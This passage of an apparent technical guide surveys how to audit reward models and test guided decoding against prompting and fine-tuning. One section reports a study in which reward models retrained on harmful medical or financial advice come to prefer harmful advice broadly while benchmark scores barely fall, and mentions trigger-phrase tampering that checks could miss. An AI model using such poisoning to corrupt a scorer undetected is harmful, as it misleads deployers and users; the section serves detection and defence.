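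Two effects can mislead someone reading the lists. Common words tend to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this tendency remained in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for "best". Also, noncommittal answers such as "depends" score well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and code fragments score badly on both, so a low score on one question is not enough to show that a model treats something as bad.

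### Values inherited from the pretrained model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" led to a larger study. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten models with a dictionary that psychologists compiled and validated. It lists words for agency (the pursuit of individual goals, such as "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships with others, such as "family" and "friendship"). They scored these words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and recorded the median rank of each category.

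On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The two families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a random Llama result favours agency more than a random Gemma result does about 61% of the time. Both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the preference was weaker in the Llama-based models, which had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words on average, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

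Ten models are a small sample, and pretrained family is confounded with size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Two further experiments make it more likely that family is the cause.

The first looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, before any reward training. For each token, the researchers computed

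½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is its probability as an answer under a Gemma model and q its probability under a Llama model. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would write. For the "greatest thing" question, the smallest Gemma 2 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama had 85,517 tokens in common. "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap tended to grow with model size.

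In the second experiment, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the difference between the two models narrowed early but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. The researchers then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different dataset, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two models close together. A reward model trained from Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma one and still differed from both at 106,000 pairs. GRM models still showed a large difference after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training is designed to preserve the pretrained model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

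Many open reward models, including those trained on the 80,000 public Skywork pairs, had less data than this. A deployer who chooses between such models is also choosing between pretrained models with different values. The study did not cover models trained on tens of millions of pairs, so it's unclear how much of the difference remains in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

It's also uncertain whether one-word answers predict judgements of long text. In 2025, Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find longer answers with very high or very low scores. They saw similar patterns, but only in one two-billion-parameter reward model, and many of the answers were ungrammatical strings that a base model would rarely write. Accuracy, completeness and format also affect the score of a full response. Neither study measured whether a model that favours "freedom" also gives higher scores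 to more individualistic advice.

A deployer can test this by scoring pairs of full answers to real prompts. The answers in each pair are matched for quality and length, but one stresses independence and the other stresses relationships. About 200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 preference. The token search is a quick way to choose which preferences to test this way.

### Comparing scores with opinion surveys

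Surveys make it possible to compare a model with particular groups of people. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used the following method:

1. Take multiple-choice survey questions for which the answers of different groups are public.
2. Score each answer option c as a response to the question q.
3. Turn the scores into shares that sum to one: exp(r(q,c)) / Σ_c′ exp(r(q,c′)).
4. Measure how far these shares are from each group's shares, and average over the questions. A result of 1 means a perfect match and 0 the greatest possible difference.

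For answers on an ordered scale, such as "very important" to "not at all important", the measure is the Wasserstein distance. It reflects what share of the answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other.

Elle compared seven open reward models with the answers of 60 groups of Americans to 493 Pew Research survey questions. The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Agreement was strongest across income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) and weak for ethnicity (0.30). The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with less formal education, those with incomes below $30,000 and those who gave their party as "Other". Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

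These rankings are hard to interpret because step 3 depends on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary in a reward model. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the four answers to a question.

| Scores of the four answers | Resulting shares | Match with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.83 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 29%, 26%, 24%, 21% | 0.88 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 64%, 24%, 9%, 3% | 0.84 |
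| 30, 20, 10, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.67 |

The last three scorers rank the answers identically, so they would make the same choices in best-of-N, but their matches range from 0.67 to 0.88. The first scorer gives every answer the same score, yet its match is 0.83. On the PRISM dataset, Elle's models ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 for all respondents together, and differences in scale could explain much of that range.

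The ranking of groups may have the same problem. A scorer that gives all answers similar scores will be closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, whatever their opinions. If people with less education or less extreme views are more evenly divided, they will rank high for every such scorer. A deployer can check for this by adding a dummy scorer that gives every answer the same score. If the dummy produces the same ranking as the reward model, the ranking is not evidence of the reward model's opinions.

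Elle also tried three ways of describing the target group in the prompt to shift the models' scores toward that group's opinions. The effects were very small, and most models matched the group better without the description. Prompting is therefore unlikely to adapt an ordinary reward model to an audience. The experiments date from 2024, and the result may not hold for newer models or for models like R3 that take a rubric as input.

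### Social-bias tests

Ghazaryan and Dönmez turned existing tests of stereotypes, safety and ethics into pairs of responses. They studied five strong reward models closely: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, ArmoRM, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B. They then ran the same tests on 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models and 11 language models scored by the log-ratio method.

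One test, StereoSet, gives a sentence about a person and possible continuations, such as one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The Skywork model preferred the continuation that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of pairs overall, but this was because opposite biases cancelled out. The figure was 36% for gender and 42% for professions, but 57% for race and 60% for religion. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. For race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred continuations that contradicted them.

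Two tests of gender bias can give different results for the same model. On Winogender, which uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, ArmoRM was almost exactly neutral, preferring the female version in 51% of pairs. On StereoSet, however, it chose the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the highest rate of the five models. The direction of the bias on Winogender also varied between models. Skywork preferred the female version in 27% of pairs and Eurus in 65%.

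Some models avoid stereotypes at the cost of relevance. Four of the five models preferred the stereotypical but coherent continuation to an unrelated sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, as a scorer that values relevance should. InternLM2 preferred the unrelated sentence in 56% of pairs. In best-of-N, a scorer like this could select off-topic responses.

That result depended on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 preferred the unrelated sentence in only 13% of pairs. Its preference for avoiding stereotypes also disappeared, falling from 59% to 45%. In a test of common-sense ethics, correct pairing and a reworded prompt raised INF-ORM's accuracy from below chance to almost 100%. Deployers should run these tests in the prompt format of the real application, with several wordings.

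RewardBench rank predicts some of the results. The table shows rank correlations between the results and RewardBench scores, both for the 24 models that have scores and for the 13 of those that are dedicated reward models.

| Result | All 24 models | Dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, moral norms and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
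| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

The two correlations for gender stereotypes are not statistically significant, and neither is the 0.48 correlation for accuracy. The size of a model's pronoun preference was almost unrelated to its rank (−0.09). The correlations for race and religion reflect differences between families of pretrained models, and they disappear when models are compared only within their own family. A high rank therefore doesn't remove the need to test the model itself. Safety accuracy varied by topic even among the five strong models. ArmoRM and Eurus preferred the safe response in 84% to 85% of pairs overall, but in only 76% of pairs about discrimination.

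All these tests are in English and rely on their makers' view of what counts as a stereotype or a moral norm. They also measure only the scores, not how much bias reaches the text that users read.

### Tampering that benchmarks miss

Someone can also change a reward model after its release, deliberately or through careless further training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful material from one narrow field makes a model behave harmfully in others. Earlier work had found this in language models. Puri and Prakash further trained two Skywork-Reward-V2 models on a small set of pairs in which harmful medical or financial advice counted as the better response. They then tested the models on pairs of sound and harmful advice from seven other fields, including law, careers and computer security.

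| Model | Harmful advice preferred in other fields | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, original | 0% | 83.8 | 96.3 |
| Altered with medical advice | 86% | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| Altered with financial advice | 97% | 79.0 | 89.8 |
| Qwen-based, original | 0% | 77.9 | 94.0 |
| Altered with medical advice | 90% | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Altered with financial advice | 95% | 74.8 | 82.2 |

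Overall benchmark scores fell by less than 5.5 points, and both altered Llama-based models still outscored the original Qwen-based one. A deployer who chose by overall score could easily pick an altered model.

The models' preference for plausible but bad advice spread widely, but they did not come to prefer harm in general. They still judged most RewardBench 2 safety items correctly. On pairs written for eight open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored, the altered Llama-based models preferred the harmful response in 17% and 37% of cases.

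For comparison, the researchers trained the same models to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The Llama-based one then preferred harmful advice in about 10% of pairs across all eight fields. In the original model, sound advice outscored harmful advice by 37 points on average. Training on politeness reduced this lead to 3 points, while training on harmful data put harmful advice ahead by 3 to 4 points. Puri and Prakash trace the shrinking gap to the last token, where the model computes its score. With either kind of training, the angle between the model's internal representations of sound and harmful advice at that token fell from 28° to about 4°. A further shift of a few degrees was then enough to reverse the order. An auditor can therefore tell from a much smaller score gap that someone has retrained the model, but not whether the new data was harmful.

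Four checks would help a deployer find such a change:

- **Files.** Download the model from the supplier's own account and compare the files' checksums with published ones. This detects changes made after publication, but not earlier ones.
- **Advice pairs.** Score new pairs of sound and harmful advice, matched for length and tone, in several fields. Even in the field where the altered models did least badly, relationship advice after medical training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 55% of the time. The chance that such a model would get 20 pairs in a row right is less than one in a million.
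- **Subscores.** Rerun the benchmark and compare each category with the supplier's published results. Safety scores fell by 7 to 12 points, about 1.4 to 4 times as much as the totals.
- **Reference scores.** Keep the model's scores for a few hundred fixed texts and recompute them after every update or new download. If they change noticeably, repeat the other checks.

These checks could miss a scorer altered to misjudge only texts that contain a particular phrase. The evidence comes from two models by one supplier, mostly with a single training run per setting. Puri and Prakash did not test what an altered scorer does to a running system. With best-of-N, a base model that rarely writes harmful advice would limit the damage.

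### Correcting a biased scorer at run time

If an audit finds a bias, the deployer can choose another scorer, retrain the current one or correct its scores as the system runs. The simplest correction for a bias toward long answers is a length penalty, which subtracts a small amount from the score for each character. A more elaborate correction uses regression to estimate how much of each score is due to length, then subtracts that amount.

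Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, change the reward model's internal activations instead. Their method, CIRM, covers five features of style: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. It has three steps:

1. Run 500 labelled examples through the reward model and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
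2. For each feature, find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with it, positively or negatively.
3. At run time, replace the activations of these neurons with their median values, so that differences in style affect the score less.

This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. The researchers tested it on two reward models, FsfairX and the Gemma-based GRM. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent, including separate results for pairs in which the better response was longer and pairs in which it was shorter.

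| Reward model and correction | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 95.1 | 77.9 | 86.7 |
| with length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 89.7 |
| with regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| with CIRM | 95.3 | 78.0 | 86.8 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| with length penalty | 88.1 | 91.0 | 89.1 |
| with regression | 90.6 | 88.4 | 88.7 |
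| with CIRM | 90.2 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of pair, but for FsfairX this is mainly because CIRM barely changed the scores. The length penalty and the regression removed much more of the bias and improved overall accuracy.

Strong corrections can overshoot. On the RM-Bench benchmark, regression raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% on pairs where the plainer response was better, but lowered it from 88% to 60% on pairs where the more elaborate response was better. The length penalty gave more balanced results and the best overall accuracy for both reward models.

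CIRM did better than the length penalty in a test of training data, but only before adjusting for length. The researchers used GRM to label preferences and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the trained model won 47.5% of comparisons with uncorrected labels, 50.1% with CIRM and 40.2% with the length penalty. After adjusting for length, the win rate was 44.5% with the length penalty and 41.9% with CIRM. A deployer can start with the length penalty, which needs no access to the model's internals, and adjust its size on real prompts.

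These results cover only style, and correcting values the same way would be harder. CIRM needs a numerical measure of the unwanted feature in every text, and a program can count exclamation marks more easily than it can measure individualism. The feature may also be relevant to the prompt, since a good answer about religious discrimination has to mention religion. For simple cases such as pronouns, a system could score both versions of a response and average the scores. This removes the preference by construction but doubles the scoring work, and its effect on output quality would need testing.

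Any correction can create a new bias. When Shinoda and colleagues used GRM with the length penalty to label training data for Gemma 2, the trained model's answers became shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. A deployer should therefore repeat every audit on the corrected scorer.

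## Testing the whole system against simpler alternatives

A scoring model can pass an audit and rank finished answers accurately but still fail to improve the system's output. A deployer therefore has to test that output and compare it with what a better prompt or a fine-tuned model would produce, since both are simpler to run.

### Why accurate ranking may not give good guidance

Suppliers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of recorded pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes how reward models whose scores for finished answers agree well with human preferences can still misguide token-by-token decoding. Suppose the prefixes of a preferred three-token answer score 0, 0 and 2, and those of the rejected answer score 1, 1 and 1. The reward model ranks the finished answers correctly, 2 against 1. But a rule that works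 token by token first compares 0 with 1, and if the base model gives both first tokens the same probability, the rule picks the one from the rejected answer.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart two scores are. ARGS adds a weighted score to each token's log-probability, so if the better token scores only 0.1 points higher than a rival that is three times as likely, the weight must be above about 11 for the better token to rank first. Recorded pairs also often come from different models and differ obviously, whereas a running system has to choose between similar candidates from one base model.

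### Policy accuracy

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured how much this matters when a system adapts its output to individual users. The paper appeared in December 2025, with a revision in January 2026. It scores a whole response by adding up the ARGS scores of its tokens:

s(y) = Σ_t [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + w · r(x, y_≤t) ].

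Policy accuracy is the share of a user's held-out pairs in which s is higher for the preferred response. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that writes the text. In the three-token example, the rewards total 2 for the preferred answer and 3 for the rejected one, so the pair counts as correct for reward-model accuracy but wrong for policy accuracy.

The experiments used three datasets. Each method learned from one group of users and then adapted to new ones.

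| Dataset | What users chose between | Training users (pairs each) | New users (pairs each) | Reward model | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | summaries of Reddit posts | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) | SmolLM2, 135M | SmolLM2, 135M to 1.7B |
| PRISM | chatbot answers | 1,232 (22) | 139 (15) | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP | titles of research papers | 485 (49) | 126 (49) | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |

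Among the personalised methods, LoRE learns a few shared scores and each user's weights on them. PReF does much the same using techniques from recommender systems, VPL infers a hidden description of the user, and MPU gives each user a small network. Two other personalised methods, PAL and P-DPO, have no policy accuracy figures for TL;DR. For comparison, Rezk and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on all users' choices together, and also ran GenARM and the unguided base model.

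| Method (TL;DR) | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 1.7B base model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRE | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged version | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary reward model, averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Base model without guidance | – | 64.6% |

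A more accurate reward model did not mean better guidance, except with LoRE. LoRE was accurate by both measures at every model size, and it was the only method to beat the unguided 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The paper summarises the relation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 to 0.09 for the larger two. A τ of 0.08 means the more accurate of two reward models also guides better 54% of the time. But with only eight methods, τ has a standard error of about 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from no relation to a moderate one. The comparison with the unguided model is also slightly uneven, because the paper divides that model's log-probability by response length but does not do the same for the guided scores.

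On PRISM, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29, and LoRE lost its advantage. Its policy accuracy was about 57%, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary reward model. VPL scored higher than the ordinary model with the two smaller base models and slightly lower with the two larger ones. These differences mean little because the policy test used one pair per user, giving each figure a standard error of about four points.

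### Pref-LaMP and generated text

Policy accuracy is still measured on responses that the guided model did not write. To judge the model's own writing, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which the system reads a research abstract and writes a title. They score the words it shares with the author's own title using ROUGE-1, which runs from 0 to 100. In the preference pairs, the author's title is the preferred response and the title of a similar paper is the rejected one.

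| Method (Pref-LaMP, 7B base model) | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 45.96 |
| Ordinary reward model, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.91 |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.17 |
| MPU, averaged version | 67.3% | 64.0% | 45.92 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 71.0% | 45.97 |
| No guidance | – | – | 45.46 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 74.7% | 47.42 |
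| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.90 |

LoRE and the ordinary reward model differ by 19 points in accuracy, but by only 0.01 in ROUGE-1 and at most 0.01 on two other measures of similarity. This suggests that guidance changed very few tokens. If so, the half-point lead over the unguided model may come mostly from ARGS always taking the top-scoring token rather than from the rewards. Where guidance did change the text substantially, as with the token-averaged reward model, the titles got worse. That reward model had the highest policy accuracy in the table, so policy accuracy doesn't predict text quality either. The τ between policy accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at all four model sizes.

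The simplest method was to put eight of the user's earlier examples in the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract. It beat the best reward method by 2.9 points at 7 billion parameters and by 1.7 at 3 billion. At 0.5 and 1.5 billion, the reward methods were ahead by about 1.5 points, so prompting with examples needs a base model that can learn from them, as most models now in use can.

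A method that selects text for high scores will produce high scores whether or not the text improves, and Pref-LaMP also provides an example of this. At 7 billion parameters, GenARM scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although they were slightly further from the authors' titles. The ordinary reward model did so 99.9% of the time, and its titles were half a point closer to the authors'. Part of the early evidence for ARGS came from scores given by the same model that had guided the text.

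A different reward model can still be a poor judge. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, found that scores from a commonly used reward model based on GPT-J agreed poorly with human ratings of a tuned model's responses. Scores from Starling-34B, which was 14 points more accurate on a cleaned test set, agreed reasonably well.

These results come only from scoring models with at most half a billion parameters. The only decoding rule tested was ARGS or a close relative, which is especially sensitive to inaccurate scores for fragments. Rezk and colleagues left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow for personalised text. An author's title is only one of many good titles, so a better one with different words would score badly. A reward model can also recognise the right title in a Pref-LaMP pair by its topic without learning anything about the author's style, which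 may be why the ordinary reward model did so well. The results are good reason to test a personalised scorer on generated text, but they don't show that scoring models in general fail to guide generation.

### Does Personalized RewardBench disagree?

In *Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026), Ma, Gao and colleagues seem more optimistic about accuracy tests. Their benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but on the personal points the first averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99% when it could read the user's list, so the difficulty lies in guessing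 what a person wants.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to steer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct by best-of-16 and to train it with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A larger Qwen model graded the results against each user's list. This judge ranked 97.5% of the benchmark's own pairs in the same order as the human raters.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (average) | Score with best-of-16 | Score after PPO |
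|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None (base model) | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The paper correctly reports that its benchmark predicts these results better than two earlier personalised ones, but the rank correlation is only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, against 0.14 or less for the earlier benchmarks. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate reward model came second in both tests. Scores on another measure, NDCG, are higher, at 0.92 and 0.93, mainly because NDCG puts about two-thirds of its weight on first place and InternLM2-7B came first in every ranking.

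The two papers therefore barely conflict. Ma and colleagues improve on weak predictors, but their own correlations are weak too. Unlike Rezk and colleagues, they also show that best-of-16 improved on the base model with all six scorers, even the one that was right only 54% of the time.

Stronger evidence for accuracy tests comes from general tasks. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, on seven sets of tasks such as mathematics, programming and factual questions. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a high correlation is easier to get across that range than among a shortlist of good models. For PPO, the benchmark only separated bad reward models from adequate ones.

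Benchmark accuracy is a reasonable way to shortlist scoring models for best-of-N when answers are right or wrong, but a poor way to choose one for personal taste or for guiding unfinished text. Nobody has yet run the same scoring models through both best-of-N and token-level guidance on both kinds of task, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the decoding method and how much from judging answers by taste rather than correctness.

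### Dependence on the pair of models

A good result with one base model may not carry over to another. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested this in *To Intervene or Not*, using Fei and colleagues' method. The method uses no reward model; a small instruction-tuned model supplies tokens wherever an untuned base model is uncertain. In these tests, the base model counted as uncertain when its most likely token had a probability below 0.4. They tried nine models in various pairs on six benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

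| Base model | Without guidance | Guided by Qwen3, 1.7B | Guided by Gemma 3, 1B | Guided by Llama 3.2, 1B | Base model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 11% | 27% | 59% | 58% | 87% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 32% | 54% | 66% | 67% | 86% |

The same base model gained 16 points from one guide and 48 from another. On other benchmarks, some pairs did worse than the base model alone. Overlap between the two models' likely tokens did not predict which pairs would work. How often the guide intervened was a better sign. On three of the six benchmarks, pairs with more interventions had significantly worse results, and Gan and colleagues treat a rate above 20% of tokens as a warning. Capping interventions at 15% lowered accuracy in all four pairs they tried, which suggests the interventions themselves weren't the main problem. Their remedy, which blends the two models' probabilities,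 made little difference on the full test sets.

When Wang and colleagues trained a prefix scorer for Controlled Decoding on scores from a Skywork reward model, results got worse even at low strength. A prefix scorer trained on UltraRM's scores brought almost no improvement, although they doubled the training prompts to 20,000. Malik and colleagues found that PPO results dropped a lot when the reward model and the language model came from different starting points. A builder should therefore test the exact reward model and language model together, and test again after replacing either one.

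### Using a preference-tuned model as the scorer

Developers often already have both a DPO-trained model and the copy from before that training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) combines the two without a separate reward model. At each step, the program discards every token whose probability under the DPO model is less than a tenth of the top token's. From the rest, it picks the token with the highest ratio of probability under the DPO model to probability under the earlier copy. TreeBoN scores prefixes with the same ratio.

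Suppose the DPO model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.04, and the earlier copy gives them 0.50, 0.15 and 0.01. The ratios are 1, 2 and 4. The third token has the highest ratio, but its probability of 0.04 is below the cut-off of 0.05, so the program picks the second token, whose probability doubled during training. Without the cut-off, the method would often pick odd tokens whose probability rose by a large factor but stayed very low.

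The method runs two models for each token, which takes about as much computation as best-of-2. Best-of-N needed four candidates to match it on Skywork preference data, and did not match it with 50 candidates on two other datasets. These tests were scored by a reward model trained on the same kind of preferences as the DPO model, which may explain part of the method's advantage. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method won 73% to 78% of comparisons with best-of-2 on the Skywork data, but only 48% to 76% on another dataset, Nectar.

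Berdoz and colleagues also collected 502 judgements from 40 people on the output of a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Raters preferred the new method to ordinary decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time, and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. With roughly 125 judgements per comparison, 58.7% is only just distinguishable from an even split. Raters also judged best-of-2 worse than ordinary decoding, although the reward model had scored it higher, which is another reason to include human judges.

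Like other log-ratio scorers, the method needs the model from before DPO, and it gave mixed results with models trained by PPO.

### Quality, speed and the cost of a change

In *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed 128-token answers from Llama-3-8B on one GPU. In their own method, a small preference-tuned model drafts tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects in parallel. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF graded the answers.

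| Method | Seconds per answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 | 5.63 |
| Speculative method | 10.7 | 6.14 |
| CARDS | 45.7 | 6.41 |
| TreeBoN | 48.1 | 6.44 |
| Best-of-10 | 58.0 | 6.37 |

The speculative method achieved about two-thirds of best-of-10's gain with 8% of its extra time. Best-of-10 took close to ten times as long as ordinary sampling, so the candidates evidently did not share the GPU efficiently, and a production server would run it faster. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025), which steers image descriptions, using ten candidates raised the time per answer from 1.35 to 6.79 seconds and reduced a measure of hallucination from 15.05 to 5.76. Thirty candidates took 14.78 seconds and reduced it to 4.53, so ten candidates achieved nearly 90% of the reduction that thirty did.

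Overhead depends on how busy the server is. For *DNAlign* (2026), which edits a model's internal activations, the time added compared with the unedited model fell to 1.9 minutes per 1,000 prompts when the server handled ten at a time. *P-Aligner* (2025), which uses a small model to rewrite the user's instruction before the main model answers, also has its largest relative overhead at small batch sizes. Best-of-N is likely to show the opposite pattern, because its extra candidates take little extra time on an idle GPU but displace other users' requests on a full one.

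In these comparisons, fine-tuning produced output as good as or better than guided decoding. The tuned models in Gan and colleagues' test scored 19 to 60 points higher than the guided ones on GSM8K. In Rashid and colleagues' comparison, DPO matched the best token-level method and ran faster. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) guided untuned models with a reward model and compared their results with those of the instruction-tuned versions. Guidance raised the average correlation from 0.26 to 0.39, so it reproduced only part of tuning's effect. Deployers who start from a tuned model have less to gain from either guidance or fine-tuning.

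| Approach | Extra work per answer | What a change of criteria takes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or examples in the prompt | reading a longer prompt | editing text |
| Fine-tuning | none | new training data and another training run |
| Best-of-N | N − 1 more answers and N scores | replacing the scorer or its weights |
| Token or segment guidance | from one extra model pass per token to thousands of scoring calls | replacing the scorer, and often training it on prefixes |

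The main advantage of a separate scorer is that a deployer can replace it quickly, though systems such as Swiss-Knife generate text very slowly. Retraining the language model may take less computation than people often assume. *Q-realign* (2026) restored the safety of fine-tuned models in 1.4 GPU-hours for 7 billion parameters and 1.9 for 9 billion. Collecting preferences and testing the result usually take far longer than the retraining run, and a new scoring model also needs both.

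### A break-even example

*HyperAlign* (2026), a paper on image generators, gives a simple formula for comparing the two kinds of cost:

total time = training time + time per prompt × number of prompts.

The paper's method took 8 GPU-hours to train and 0.83 hours to generate images for 1,000 prompts. A competing method that needed no training took 66 hours for the same prompts. Even counting training, the paper's method therefore took less total time for more than about 123 prompts.

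The same calculation works for text. If training takes C seconds of GPU time and decoding-time steering adds s seconds to each answer, training uses less GPU time in total after C/s answers. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) estimates that 100 fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 6,000 examples each, take about 80 GPU-hours, or about 2,880 seconds per run. The values of s below come from the timings for Llama-3-8B.

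| Steering method | Extra seconds per answer | Answers that repay one training run | Answers that repay 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 51.5 | 56 | 5,600 |
| CARDS | 39.2 | 73 | 7,300 |
| Speculative method | 4.2 | 690 | 69,000 |

A real project falls between the last two columns because developers rarely get the settings right on the first attempt. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, 100 runs cost $160, best-of-10 adds 2.9 cents to each answer, and the speculative method adds 0.2 cents.

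The count of answers toward break-even restarts whenever the criteria change, because the model must be retrained. For a service that gives 1,000 answers a day and revises its criteria every 30 days, 100 training runs per revision would take 80 GPU-hours in total. Over the same 30,000 answers, best-of-10 would take 429 extra GPU-hours and the speculative method 35. If every user has separate criteria, each has to reach the break-even number on their own, and many will never ask enough questions to do so.

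These figures are rough. The training estimate assumes a different GPU from the timings, and preference training needs more computation per example than ordinary fine-tuning. Better batching would reduce the extra cost of best-of-10. The example also leaves out the cost of people's time, making the scoring model, and tuning the small model that the speculative method relies on. A deployer should replace these estimates with measured values and compare only methods that reach the required quality.

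### A test protocol

The following test assumes that the builder has already set the strength of steering and audited the scoring model's values.

1. **Write down the decision rule.** State which quality has to improve, by how much, and what delay and cost per answer are acceptable. Do this before looking at any results.
2. **Collect fresh prompts.** Use real requests that played no part in tuning, and include rare but serious cases. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% probability takes about 200 comparisons without ties, and 55% takes about 780.
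3. **Run the simpler alternatives.** Test the base model alone, with carefully written instructions and with retrieved examples. Add a fine-tuned version if one is feasible, and best-of-4 with the same scoring model. Spend similar effort on tuning each.
4. **Add two controls.** Run the steering program with a scorer that returns the same number for everything, which reveals any effect of the decoding rule itself. Then choose at random among the real system's candidates, which separates the scorer's contribution from that of the model that wrote them.
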